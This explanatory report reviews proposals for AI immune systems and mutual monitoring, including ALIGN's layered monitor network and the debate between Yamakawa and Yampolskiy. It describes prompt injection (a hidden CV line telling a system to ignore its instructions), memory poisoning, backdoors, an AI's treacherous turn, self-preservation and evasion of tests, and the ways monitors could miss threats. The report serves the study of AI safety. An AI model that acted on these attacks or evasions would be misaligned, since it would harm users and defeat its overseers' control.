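# Immune-system and mutual-monitoring proposals for AI safety

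## What is an immune system for AI, and where does the idea come from?

An AI immune system is a proposed safety arrangement in which many AI monitors, spread across a network or a whole economy, detect harmful behaviour by other AI systems and contain it. The name comes from the vertebrate immune system, which protects the body with vast numbers of cells and no central organ controlling them. Computer scientists used the comparison in the 1990s to design defences against computer viruses and break-ins. Researchers have returned to it since 2025 because AI systems now act on their own, in large numbers, and interact with one another. Most recent proposals are designs, and few people have built or tested any part of them.

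Suppose an online wholesale market has several thousand AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model given goals, tools and permissions so that it can act over many steps without a human directing each one. Most of these agents trade. They look for suppliers, negotiate price and delivery, and pay from accounts their owners have opened. A few hundred others only watch, comparing logs of messages and payments with the market's normal activity. If a selling agent starts sending messages that get its customers' agents to disclose account details, one monitor flags the pattern, others check it, and together they slow the seller's connection, cut it off from its customers or shut it down. These steps, which are meant to stop harm from spreading, are called containment. If the traders also watch the monitors, and the monitors watch one another, the arrangement is called mutual monitoring.

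The market is imaginary, but agent populations of that size exist. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, a paper by the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in Japan, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only. Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents within a week. According to ALIGN, attacks on the agents and manipulation of their reputations happened faster than the platform's operators could follow.

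### Misaligned agents and hijacked agents

The seller in the example might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its owner or the public did not want it to have. Its owner asked for higher sales, and training, rather than an attack, left it with a tendency to get them by any method that works, including stealing account details. Or it might be a hijacked agent, meaning that its original goals were acceptable but an outsider turned it to other ends.

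The most common way to hijack an agent is with a prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. In the market, a similar line could be hidden in a product description or a supplier's email. According to NIST, the US standards agency, attackers may want the agent to send out its user's private data, for example, or to download and run malicious code.

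Prompt injection works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers can defend against it by scanning for suspicious text, training models to prioritise real instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre objects that these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none internally. The agency prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf.

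Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, a design for defences inside a single agent, note that an attacker can hijack even a fully aligned agent and use it to do harm by planting false entries in its memory or tampering with its tools. Strong defences against outsiders, however, do nothing about an agent whose own goals are harmful. NIST counts both problems as security risks in a request for information published in the Federal Register (2026). A monitor reading the market's logs might see the same messages in either case, but the remedies differ. An operator may be able to clean a hijacked agent's memory and put it back to work, whereas a misaligned agent would behave as it did before.

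### The immunology that the proposals borrow

The proposals use only a small part of immunology. The body's first defenses are barriers such as skin, mucous membranes and stomach acid. The next is the innate response, which starts immediately or within hours, according to *Introduction to immunology and immune disorders* (Marshall, Upton and colleagues, 2024). Its cells have receptors for structures that many microbes share, such as components of bacterial cell walls, so a limited range of cells can respond to many kinds of microbes.

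An identity check at the entrance to the market would be a barrier, and a fixed rule against known attack phrases would be an innate response. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the stock phrases of prompt injection, such as "you are now", to the molecular patterns that innate receptors detect. It also adds format checks that reject malformed input before it reaches the model. Its counterpart to inflammation is a state of alert in which extra checks switch on and the system runs more slowly until the threat has passed.

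The adaptive response is slower and far more specific. T cells and B cells each carry a receptor for one particular chemical structure, called an antigen, and the few cells whose receptors match a new invader multiply. Most of these cells die when the infection ends, but some survive as memory cells, which make the next response to the same invader faster and stronger. Vaccination relies on this memory. Monitors with an adaptive response would identify the features of a fraud that none of them had seen before, then store the description and share it, so that they could quickly stop a second seller who tried the same fraud.

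All of this depends on telling self from non-self, or what belongs to the body from what does not. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet introduced the idea. *The immune system as a regulator of normal physiology* (2026) defines tolerance as the immune system's lack of response to the body's own antigens, and autoimmunity as the loss of that tolerance. Part of tolerance comes from the thymus, an organ that eliminates most of the T cells that would react to the body's own tissue. Regulatory T cells, which Shimon Sakaguchi discovered in 1995, protect against autoimmune disease elsewhere in the body by monitoring and restraining other immune cells. Many researchers had thought that the thymus was the whole mechanism. Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

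In an AI immune system, abnormal behaviour corresponds to non-self, and interference with harmless agents corresponds to autoimmunity. For example, an agent that halves its prices to clear a warehouse looks abnormal, and cutting it off would be an autoimmune error. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) compare the features of immune systems, cybersecurity and AI alignment. They match immune tolerance, for example, with damping oversensitive misalignment detectors, but caution that the correspondence between the fields is not one-to-one.

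### Computer immunology in the 1990s

The first people to build on the analogy wanted to stop computer viruses. Jeffrey Kephart of IBM's research laboratory described the problem in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*. Specialists knew of about 2,000 viruses for the DOS operating system, and two or three new ones appeared each day. For each virus, a human expert analyzed the code, sometimes over several days, and chose a signature, a string of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that identified the virus and was unlikely to appear in a legitimate program. Customers typically received updates monthly, whereas the Internet worm of 1988 had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day.

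Kephart's design replaced the expert with automatic steps. Monitors on each computer looked for altered files and for activity typical of viruses. If they detected something and the scanner found no known virus, the system ran and copied a set of decoy programs meant only to be infected. Any decoy that changed almost certainly held a sample of the virus. Software then found the code that all the samples shared and picked as the signature the stretch with the lowest estimated chance of appearing in ordinary programs. The computer would store the signature so that it could recognise the virus immediately the next time. It would also send neighbouring machines a "kill signal" containing the signature and any repair instructions. Infected neighbours would pass the signal on, while healthy ones would only store the information.

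IBM had already built some of these components into its commercial anti-virus product, and its virus laboratory used the ones that dealt with unknown viruses to analyse new samples. Over three years the decoys captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses and the software extracted signatures for roughly 1,500, with one human expert working half-time. The kill signal existed only in theoretical models, and Kephart listed the spread of mistaken signals among the unsolved problems. Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer (1997) reported in *An immune system for cyberspace* that the group had a system that could derive and deploy a remedy for an unknown virus within minutes.

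Kephart had trouble applying the notion of self to computers. A body's chemistry stays stable for life, so an immune system can attack whatever is unfamiliar. Computer users, however, install new programs all the time. A system that rejected every new program would be useless, and people who lose legitimate work to a false alarm tend to turn the protection off. His design therefore treated new software as harmless by default and looked for signs of a virus as well as novelty.

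Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico tried to define self by what a program does. In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and stored every short sequence that occurred in normal use. Their example uses sequences of three calls. A program that opens a file, reads it, maps it into memory, then maps, opens, reads and maps again produces four distinct sequences. If an intruder's code replaces the second read with a map, two of the five sequences in the new trace are not in the store, a mismatch of 40%.

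For real programs, the group used sequences of six calls. The normal behaviour of sendmail, a mail program, consisted of only 891 such sequences. When the researchers compared one program's store with the activity of a different program, 40% to 80% of sequences failed to match. Actual intrusions generally produced fewer mismatches, 1% to 20%, but these were still clear in their tests. The group called the results preliminary, since the tests covered only three programs and a limited set of intrusions, and the analysis was done afterwards rather than live. Normal behaviour also changed during a four-month trial in everyday use, when the store for a printing program grew from 171 sequences to 354, mostly because of network errors under heavy load.

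The same article describes a second method, negative selection, which generates detectors at random and discards those that match self, much as the thymus does with T cells. In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest used an artificial immune system to protect a whole network. Two of the group's more general principles matter more for AI agents than either method. The first is diversity, which means giving each site its own detectors so that an attacker who evades one site's detectors has not evaded them all. The second, which mutual monitoring applies to AI agents, is that the parts of a system should protect one another because none of them is secure by itself. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists this principle as "no trusted components".

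### From programs to agents

In *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (1995), Kephart and his co-authors at IBM predicted that within a few years intelligent agents moving through networks would be fertile ground for a new kind of virus. Agents built on language models took much longer to arrive, and they are harder to monitor than a mail program. Shen and colleagues observe that the earlier work dealt with static software and network traffic, while an agent reasons continuously and pursues goals.

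Normal behavior is harder to describe for a negotiating agent than for sendmail, where a few hundred short sequences could be enough. The agent composes new sentences for every customer, and an odd message may be shrewd bargaining or the start of a fraud. Attackers often use plain language too, and they can reword it endlessly, so a fixed signature catches less. They can also exploit an agent's memory. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three forged memory records changed which tools an agent chose, with a success rate above 70%. Decoys may also be less useful. The viruses Kephart dealt with infected decoys because their code led them there, but ALIGN cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI models now commonly distinguish tests from real use.

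### Three uses of the phrase

People currently use "immune system" for three different kinds of AI defence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In its broadest use, the phrase means protecting society from people who misuse AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls for "defensive AI" as a third pillar of US policy, alongside export controls and safeguards built into models. These specialised systems would protect infrastructure by learning what normal activity looks like and reacting to departures from it, for example in a power grid's control systems or a laboratory that makes DNA to order. Banks already use this kind of anomaly detection to flag fraudulent payments.

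*Agent-Native Immune System* and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* use the idea more narrowly, to protect a single agent from hostile input. Their defences are placed around or inside the agent and cover what it reads, what it remembers and which tools it may call. The "non-self" they defend against is mainly injected instructions and forged memories.

The phrase can also mean mutual monitoring across a population of agents, as in the wholesale market. ALIGN's *AI Immune System (AIS)* proposes this for society as a whole, with AI systems that monitor one another and neutralise deviant agents. An agent is deviant if the monitoring system treats its behaviour as outside acceptable bounds, whoever sets those bounds.

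This report covers single-agent protection and mutual monitoring. The boundaries are not sharp, since ALIGN's plan also covers catastrophic acts that people commit through AI, and the upper layers of Shen and colleagues' design let agents share defences. But the two approaches have different weaknesses. An agent's internal defences can stop a hijacking, but Shen and colleagues concede that they may fail to recognise the agent's own harmful goals as non-self. Outside monitors have a chance of catching both problems because they judge what the agent does, but they are also AI systems that an attacker can hijack.

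## Why let AI systems do the watching, and who would set the rules?

Hiroshi Yamakawa, the University of Tokyo researcher whose vision ALIGN is trying to put into technical form, thinks people cannot watch AI agents for much longer, even if attackers can hijack the AI monitors that would replace them. His first reason is pursuit failure, which means that people are too slow to keep up with a large society of AI agents. His second is imposed failure, which means that human values are too unstable to serve as an external standard for AI systems.

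ALIGN treats pursuit failure and imposed failure as independent problems with separate remedies. It proposes having AI systems do the monitoring to address the first, and letting them develop the standards as well to address the second. Someone can accept AI monitors and still want people to write the rules, and the case for AI monitors is much stronger than the case for AI-developed standards.

### Pursuit failure

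According to ALIGN, human oversight lags behind AI in speed, scale and institutions. Its evidence on speed comes from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models' abilities. Researchers developed MMLU-Pro because the best models had reached the ceiling of an older test, MMLU, and models reached the ceiling of the new test within a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from single digits to about 50% in under a year. These results show that test-writers struggle to keep ahead of the models, but they have little to do with supervision, because a model that scores well on an exam may still be easy to catch stealing account details.

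The argument about scale is more directly relevant to monitoring. ALIGN describes a cascade of errors that spreads through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people take ten minutes to notice and 30 minutes to act. If a selling agent in the imaginary wholesale market tricked one customer every second, it would trick 600 customers before anyone noticed and 1,800 before anyone cut it off. ALIGN cites no incident to support these times, but it is plausible that errors could spread between AI systems faster than people can respond.

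A company that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors, so nobody takes responsibility for infrastructure that would protect the whole industry. AI monitors do not solve this institutional problem, because someone still has to pay for them and persuade rival companies to give them access.

ALIGN's main practical example is Moltbook, where attacks outpaced the operators' response. Some attackers exploited flaws in the site's database. The agents were fairly simple and similar, and ALIGN expects the gap between attacks and response to grow enormously when more capable agents arrive. This account comes from the proponents and includes no comparison with AI monitors working on the same site. It suggests that a new platform's staff could not keep up with tens of thousands of agents, but not that a network of monitors would have kept up. The database flaws are also weak evidence for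 mutual monitoring, since an engineer can fix them without watching any agent.

### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

Both of Yamakawa's arguments draw on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long argued that people will be unable to explain, predict or control sufficiently advanced AI. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he adds that nobody can monitor such systems well enough to foresee all their capabilities.

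His definition of monitoring is demanding. Let A be an AI system, I the set of inputs it might receive, and U the set of its possible outputs that would show advanced capabilities. Monitoring is then a function

M(A): I → P(U),

where P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. In other words, for any input, the monitor must name in advance the exact combination of advanced capabilities that will appear. If there were only two, say writing working attack code and talking other agents out of their passwords, the monitor would have four possible answers: neither, one, the other or both. With 20 capabilities it would have more than a million. A smoke alarm would fail a test like this, because it reacts to fires and does not predict them.

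Yampolskiy gives more than a dozen reasons why advanced AI will fail it too. Some concern the people doing the monitoring, who react far more slowly than computers and cannot follow reasoning more complex than their own. Others concern the number of agents, which could reach trillions. The most important ones for an AI immune system concern the AI itself:

- **Emergence.** Models acquire skills that nobody set out to teach them, and developers may discover a skill only when some input happens to bring it out. Yampolskiy's example is GPT-4, which could play chess and write programs without explicit training in either. Some researchers reply that these skills were already present in weaker form in smaller models. He answers that this does not help with skills for which nobody tests.
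- **The treacherous turn.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term describes an AI that cooperates until it has enough power to stop cooperating. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests.
- **Undetectable backdoors.** Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can make it change its answer whenever an input carries a tiny secret alteration. In the strongest version, even an inspector with the full code cannot efficiently tell this model from an honest one.
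- **Computational irreducibility.** The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea is that some systems allow no short cuts, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step.

ALIGN calls Yampolskiy's results impossibility theorems, but most of the 2024 paper is informal argument. The backdoor result is a proof, and he also cites one about whether an observer can always tell if a robot's program will obey a set of formal rules. Some of his other arguments matter much less here. For example, nobody can directly observe whether an AI has experiences, but a market can stop a fraud without anyone knowing that.

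Yampolskiy still thinks monitoring can partly help. He suggests that developers keep full logs and let AI systems check one another's source code and behaviour. He also repeats a suggestion by the researcher Alexey Turchin to run several copies of an AI on slightly different versions of the same task and turn them all off if their plans diverge sharply.

### What changes when the monitor is an AI

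ALIGN claims that Yampolskiy's results assume a human monitor, which is wrong about the monitorability paper, where Yampolskiy writes that his conclusion holds "even if an AI Monitor is not human". ALIGN later acknowledges this and gives a better reply, that Yampolskiy is mainly discussing the prediction of capabilities, whereas an immune system mainly detects bad behaviour once it starts. Yamakawa combines the two replies by sorting the arguments into three tiers, according to how much changes when an AI does the monitoring.

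Yamakawa estimates that roughly a third of the arguments concern human speed, reaction time and comprehension, and these are in the tier that he thinks disappears entirely. AI monitors in the wholesale market could read every message as it arrived, which would remove the ten-minute delay. His view is convincing about speed, with two exceptions that Yampolskiy raises. Two AI systems can run at such different speeds that one cannot usefully watch the other, and some events are too fast for any system to stop. Yamakawa's view is less convincing about comprehension, because reading a thousand contracts a second does not guarantee that a monitor will understand a clever one. That depends on how capable the monitor is compared with the agent that wrote the contract.

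Yamakawa places this gap in capability in a middle tier of problems, along with the opacity of neural networks and the large number of agents. AI monitors reduce these problems but don't remove them. When a seller switches to a more powerful model, the market's staff can upgrade their monitors, even though they can't make themselves cleverer. They can also add monitors as the market grows, and an AI may partly understand another model's inner workings when a person wouldn't understand them at all.

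Yampolskiy foresaw the upgrades and thinks they create a new danger. He argues that agents can monitor only less advanced agents, so a monitor would have to be more advanced than its target, and people might then lose control of the monitor. The two sides could also enter an arms race. Yamakawa accepts the warning and proposes many modest monitors instead of one highly capable one, so that the others would notice if one went bad. This works only to the extent that the monitors' mistakes are independent. ALIGN also calls for the monitoring side to keep an advantage in resources, which brings back part of the danger Yampolskiy described.

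The last tier contains emergence, the treacherous turn, backdoors and irreducibility. Yamakawa agrees that these apply no matter who does the monitoring, but claims that AI monitors would cope with the consequences far better than people would.

The first of these is emergence. The selling agents might discover, without being trained to, that they can fix prices by signalling to one another through the order in which they list their goods. No monitor would have predicted this. Yamakawa argues that people might need days or months to notice it, while an AI monitor could register the change in milliseconds. The monitor could do so only if it was already measuring the order of the listings, and it would miss any skill that an agent had but was not yet using.

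Yamakawa's answer on the treacherous turn is weaker. He argues that an AI would have to falsify entire statistical patterns continuously to deceive an AI monitor, and that deceiving a whole network of monitors is harder still. But suppose that a payments agent handles money honestly for two years, until it holds a third of the market's deposits, and then transfers everything to its own account. It has nothing to falsify, because its record is honest until the theft. A hundred monitors would have found no more in that record than one. They would do better against an agent that had to prepare, for example by recruiting accomplices, because preparation leaves traces. Without such traces, they can only react quickly, and the loss depends on how much the agent can take in the first few seconds.

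A backdoor creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the market buys a credit-checking model whose developer has secretly made it approve any application with a certain pattern in the last few digits. Yamakawa concedes that no monitor could find the backdoor in advance, but expects AI monitors to detect the odd behaviour when somebody uses it. They probably would if someone used it a thousand times in a day, but a single wrong approval looks like all the correct ones. The monitors may be classifiers too, and one with a backdoor would approve every message that carried the right mark. Yampolskiy advises anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source to assume this risk exists.

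Yamakawa notes that AI monitors can run step-by-step simulations that would be impractical for people. But if an agent's behavior is irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict it, the simulation finishes ahead of the agent only if the monitor has the faster computer.

Yamakawa describes the gains in this tier as "orders of magnitude", and ALIGN says the same about the speed of detecting new capabilities. Neither gives a measurement to support this. ALIGN's first empirical test, a competition to detect collusion between AI agents in insurance assessments, was still running when ALIGN made the claim. Computers process messages faster than people do, but we can't infer from this how many more frauds they would catch or how many honest agents they would cut off by mistake.

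People can also check the AI monitors' work afterwards. Suppose the market's monitors report that they have shut down 40 sellers for fraud. The owner could not follow the trades or the verdicts as they happened, but staff could read the logs for ten of the cases the next morning, since an audit does not have to run at machine speed. The logs that Yampolskiy recommends would help, and better tools might later find deceptions in them that earlier tools missed. These checks require accurate logs and auditors who can understand them. Once the agents' dealings become too complicated for auditors to understand, people will have to trust the monitors.

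Yamakawa's shift from prediction to detection survives these objections. Yampolskiy's definition requires foresight, so his argument does not rule out a network that only catches and contains. Yamakawa compares this kind of network to the body's immune system, which misses cancers and attacks healthy tissue, but which nobody would choose to live without. The comparison shows that an imperfect defence can be worth having, but a market that rejects mutual monitoring still has other defences. It could limit what each agent may spend, require a person's approval for large transfers, or give its staff better detection software. Mutual monitoring has to be compared with those measures as well as with having no defence.

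### Imposed failure

The second half of Yamakawa's argument is about the rules. Developers currently give models their standards in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. Constitutional AI has the model correct its own answers according to written principles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from people's behaviour. ALIGN objects that all three methods still take their standards from people, and that this arrangement is breaking down. Models may have abilities beyond what any available test can measure, they may have memorised the test questions, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Yamakawa adds that human values contradict one another, change over time and differ between cultures.

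ALIGN's three symptoms are real problems with checking whether an AI meets a standard, whoever wrote it. An agent that behaves well only during tests could evade a rule written by other AI systems as easily as one written by people. Human disagreement about values is a more serious objection to human-written standards. But countries disagree about consumer protection and revise their laws, and traders still manage to follow the law wherever they do business. Norms that arose among AI agents might be no more stable, since the agents would change with every new model.

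ALIGN also cites Yampolskiy's work to show that standards imposed by people must fail in principle. His monitorability paper gives this claim little support. His definition already includes a set of safety criteria, and he recommends monitors that stay "amenable to human understanding and control". He is pessimistic about human oversight but does not propose that AI systems write the criteria.

### Emergent Machine Ethics

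Yamakawa's alternative is Emergent Machine Ethics, a research programme on how ethical norms could arise from interaction among AI systems, people and hybrids of the two. In *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025), Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues contrast a "control paradigm", in which people supervise AI from above, with a "symbiosis paradigm", in which people and AI develop norms together. They want to find out when such norms would form and last, and to build a system in which humans and AI systems evaluate one another's conduct. An AI immune system would enforce the resulting standards.

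Their theory uses the evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept from game theory. A strategy is stable if, when almost everyone follows it, the few who try something else do worse. If E(x, y) is what an agent gains by playing x against an agent that plays y, then honest dealing, H, resists cheating, C, when E(H, H) is greater than E(C, H).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two honest traders gain 3 each from a deal, while a cheat gains 5 from an honest partner. Cheating is more profitable, so honesty is unstable. Now suppose that other agents catch a cheat with probability p and leave it with nothing. The cheat's average gain falls to 5(1 − p), which is less than 3 if monitors catch more than 40% of cheats. If monitoring itself costs nothing, honesty is then the best policy for every trader, whatever its values. Yamakawa and colleagues list the real conditions for convergence among their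 unsolved problems.

ALIGN's case for emergent norms is that most AI systems, whatever their final goals, have reason to preserve themselves and to want a stable society, because they cannot achieve much without either. The idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is called instrumental convergence. ALIGN argues that agents will tend to look for ways around a rule imposed from outside, but have less reason to evade one on which their own survival depends. It adds that digital agents have less to fight over than animals do, since copying information takes almost no resources and sharing knowledge does not use it up. Yamakawa's "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", explained in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), is that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions.

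The main objection is that an order can be good for AI systems without being good for people, as the trading example shows. Suppose that every seller gains 3 by keeping prices high, while a seller that undercuts the rest gains 5. If the others detect undercutting with probability p and boycott the offender until it has nothing, high prices are stable whenever p is greater than 0.4. This is the same condition as the one for honesty, but here it sustains a cartel. The monitors would treat a seller with fair prices as deviant, and human customers would pay the higher prices. The calculation leaves out the customers' losses because it counts only the sellers' gains.

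Shared interests also give little protection to anyone the others no longer need. While AI agents depend on people for electricity, repairs and business, a norm against harming people may serve the agents well. If they could do without human labour and people could not resist them, self-interest would give them little reason to keep the norm, so it would depend on the agents valuing people for their own sake.

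Instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold the AI society's norms together in ALIGN, could also turn that society against people. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) starts from the prediction that advanced AI will seek to control humans because they are an uncertain factor in its plans. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa told a public discussion in Tokyo that "betrayal", in which an AI pushes humanity aside to preserve itself, is a distinctive risk of superintelligence.

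The argument from digital abundance also has a gap, because computing power, electricity and customers are limited even if knowledge can be copied freely. Yamakawa and colleagues count limited computing resources among the constraints on AI systems, and hope that well-designed constraints will encourage cooperation. They may be right, but that is different from arguing that agents will cooperate because they have little to compete for.

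Inoue uses Aristotle's classification of governments to separate the question of how many rule from the question of whose benefit they rule for. A single dominant AI could be a philosopher king or a tyrant. A network of AI systems and people who depend on one another would be rule by the many, which Inoue considers the most promising arrangement, partly because the network's collapse would threaten every AI's own goals. It could still decay into mob rule if agents chased short-term gains, exhausted shared resources or passed on one another's errors. Spreading power among many monitors therefore doesn't determine whose benefit they rule for, since a group like the sellers' cartel can share power and still serve only its members.

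Yamakawa concedes part of this. He notes that a body's immune system clearly serves the body, but whom an AI society's immune system would serve remains open. He treats what the survival of an AI society would mean for humanity as a separate question. Under the ALIGN plan, the immune system would enforce the emerging standards, and data from its operation would be used to validate the theory behind them. If the agents all settled on a harmful norm and followed it faithfully, the data might show an orderly society, which would make the harm hard to notice.

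### Human Co-creation Groundwork

Proponents answer the objection with Human Co-creation Groundwork, the part of Emergent Machine Ethics meant to give people a lasting influence on the norms. In the early stages, people would teach AI systems human values through imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and extensions of Constitutional AI. Yamakawa and colleagues want developers to explain the reasons for these values, respond to mistakes with dialogue and gradually give the systems more autonomy. They think the way people treat today's AI may shape how a superintelligence sees humanity. In the mature stage, people and AI systems would influence each other, and the systems would point out ethical inconsistencies in human society.

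Several of these are the same methods that ALIGN says are failing. Yamakawa and colleagues reply that they would use them to set the starting conditions for norms that then develop by themselves, rather than to keep AI under permanent control. But if models can hide their real behaviour during tests, developers cannot be sure that the models have adopted the starting values. Even if they have, they might drift away from those values once people stop enforcing them. Under permanent control, developers could at least try to correct the drift.

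ALIGN describes its work as "groundwork, not control" and says that it can only raise the probability of standards that people would accept. Yamakawa and colleagues say their framework is still theoretical. They call convergence on shared ethics a hope, and they do not know whether a truly cooperative relationship with a more powerful intelligence is possible.

For the near future, people would still set many of the rules. Under ALIGN's plan, humans would lead the first phase, and the system would become more autonomous over about ten years. One planned component would turn international agreements, which are standards imposed by people, into code that automatically flags violations. Researchers in formal methods work on imposing such standards more precisely, by specifying ethical requirements in advance and verifying that software meets them. Some of them met the emergent-ethics group in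 Singapore in January 2026 to discuss collaboration, according to the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*.

### The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto

These ideas reached a wider public through the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, which Yamakawa published in June 2025 and invited people to sign. Its central claim is that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, to live in symbiosis and protect one another's well-being. The manifesto grew out of older work, including Yamakawa's 2024 paper *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, which starts from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes and asks how people might survive and do well anyway. He acknowledged in the paper that this research might never be needed, because superintelligence might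 take more than a century to arrive, humanity might stop its development, or someone might find a way to control it.

Some people were reluctant to sign. An NDTV opinion column, *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, called equality "the sensitive part" of the plan, because people want to keep believing they are superior to machines. Yamakawa, in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, acknowledged "voices of hesitation" and started a series of public discussions to address them. At the first one he argued that humanity already faces catastrophic risks of its own making, such as nuclear weapons, and that friendly AIs might take over managing such technologies. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* gives this as part of his reason for preferring partnership with AI to a future in which humans stand alone. Handing over that control would require a great deal of trust, since a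 hostile AI in charge of nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous than one without them.

The sharpest objection came from a reader of the Manifesto's online announcement, who wrote that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require people to have already solved the alignment or control problem. Otherwise, the reader argued, the superintelligence could do something catastrophic, and eventually it would. Another reader replied that the Manifesto supports more work on alignment and control, that coexistence need not be equal, and that Yamakawa accepts how little humanity could offer an all-powerful AI. On this reading, the plan is meant for a future in which control has failed and superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

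The first reader had grounds for the point about equality, since the announcement referred to humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms" and Yamakawa and colleagues later described their aim as an egalitarian relationship. The defence is stronger if one drops the claim of equality and treats symbiosis as a fallback, which needs some alignment but not perfect alignment. A superintelligence with no regard for people would have no reason to keep to norms that protect them, and Human Co-creation Groundwork can give it that regard only if at least some of today's alignment methods work.

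## What designs have been proposed?

ALIGN would surround AI agents with a worldwide network of monitors, while Shen and colleagues would build defences into each agent. Jon Kurishita, a retired cybersecurity engineer in Japan who now does freelance alignment research, would divide the AI world into controlled zones and use a separate network to deal with dangerous agents outside them. All three designs remain mostly unimplemented.

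### The ALIGN proposal

In *AI Immune System* (2026), which announces a public competition, ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter describes two foundations for the project it runs. One is a register that records who each AI agent is and whether its history gives reason to trust it. The other is a system for agents to monitor one another and intervene when behaviour goes out of bounds. Monitoring depends on the register, because cutting off an agent that sells dishonestly achieves little if it can return under a new name.

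A small part of the register may already exist. According to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the head of ALIGN's partner company bitgrit said at a public event in July 2025 that the company uses verifiable credentials, a kind of digital certificate, to show who made an AI model and that nobody has tampered with it. People in bitgrit's community also audit the models. A certificate like this can expose an altered model, but a prompt injection changes only what the agent reads, so a hijacked agent would still have a valid certificate.

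The monitoring network has four layers, with reports of trouble passing up through them and instructions passing down. For example, a tool supplier's selling agent in the wholesale market might start asking its customers' agents for their account details.

The edge sensors would be the first layer to detect a problem. These are small programs that continuously read agents' behaviour logs and their use of resources such as computing power. They would use a technique called Behavioral Embedding Anomaly Detection (BEAD), which turns an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and measures how far the list is from normal. A very simple list might contain the messages sent per hour, the percentage of them that ask for account details, and the number of sales. If the seller's usual hour is (40, 0, 12) and its latest hour is (300, 60, 12), the sensor would flag it. Real lists would be much longer,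 and most of their numbers would not have such simple meanings.

Two other technologies would give the sensors more evidence. Dynamic Lineage Proof tracks where an agent's code came from and every change to it, so it might show that the supplier installed an update from an unknown developer that morning. The AI Mutual Surveillance Protocol is the network over which agents watch and report on one another. Two customers' agents might use it to report that the seller had asked for their passwords.

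These reports would go to a local guardian, which combines signals from the sensors and can respond immediately. It might slow the seller down by limiting its computing power, or isolate it so that it keeps running but cannot reach anyone. The guardian could take either step without approval from a higher level.

But if the seller also traded in four other markets, each with its own guardian, the first guardian would refer the case to a regional hub, where many monitoring nodes would vote on it. They would use Lightning BFT, a protocol that, according to ALIGN, should produce agreement in one to three seconds even if attackers control some of the nodes. If the nodes voted to isolate the seller, the guardians in all five markets would do so.

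The hub could also consult Smart Treaty Hooks, which are international agreements written as smart contracts (programs that run automatically when certain conditions hold). If several countries had banned agents from collecting one another's passwords, the program would flag any breach without waiting for a complaint. This would work well for a rule about passwords, which a program can check, but a treaty against "unfair" or "manipulative" trading would be much harder to turn into code. Many of the disputes that matter to people are about words like these.

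At the top, the Global Nervous Net would combine reports from every region and update the policies that the lower layers follow. If sellers in Asia and Europe began using the same trick within an hour, it could send a description to edge sensors everywhere. It could also spread a mistake, such as an overly broad rule that might get honest sellers cut off on several continents at once. ALIGN describes the layers as independent, so a local guardian should keep working if the global layer fails, but this would not protect against a bad instruction that the guardian accepts.

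### From dialogue to human judgment

The last of the six technologies, the Hierarchical Automated Decision System (HADS), works across all four layers and decides how severe the response should be. As the threat grows, the response escalates from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, and finally human judgment.

Dialogue could prevent some false alarms. A monitor might ask the seller why it wants account details and learn that the market's new refund system requires them. If the explanation turned out to be false, the monitors would restrict the seller's messages and then isolate it. At the 2025 event, the AI safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi suggested a much broader use of language, which he called "cognitive warfare against AI". Where people cannot physically shut AI agents down, he said, they might influence the beliefs of whole groups of agents, as an election campaign influences voters.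 The danger is that an attacker may be able to persuade such agents to misbehave just as easily.

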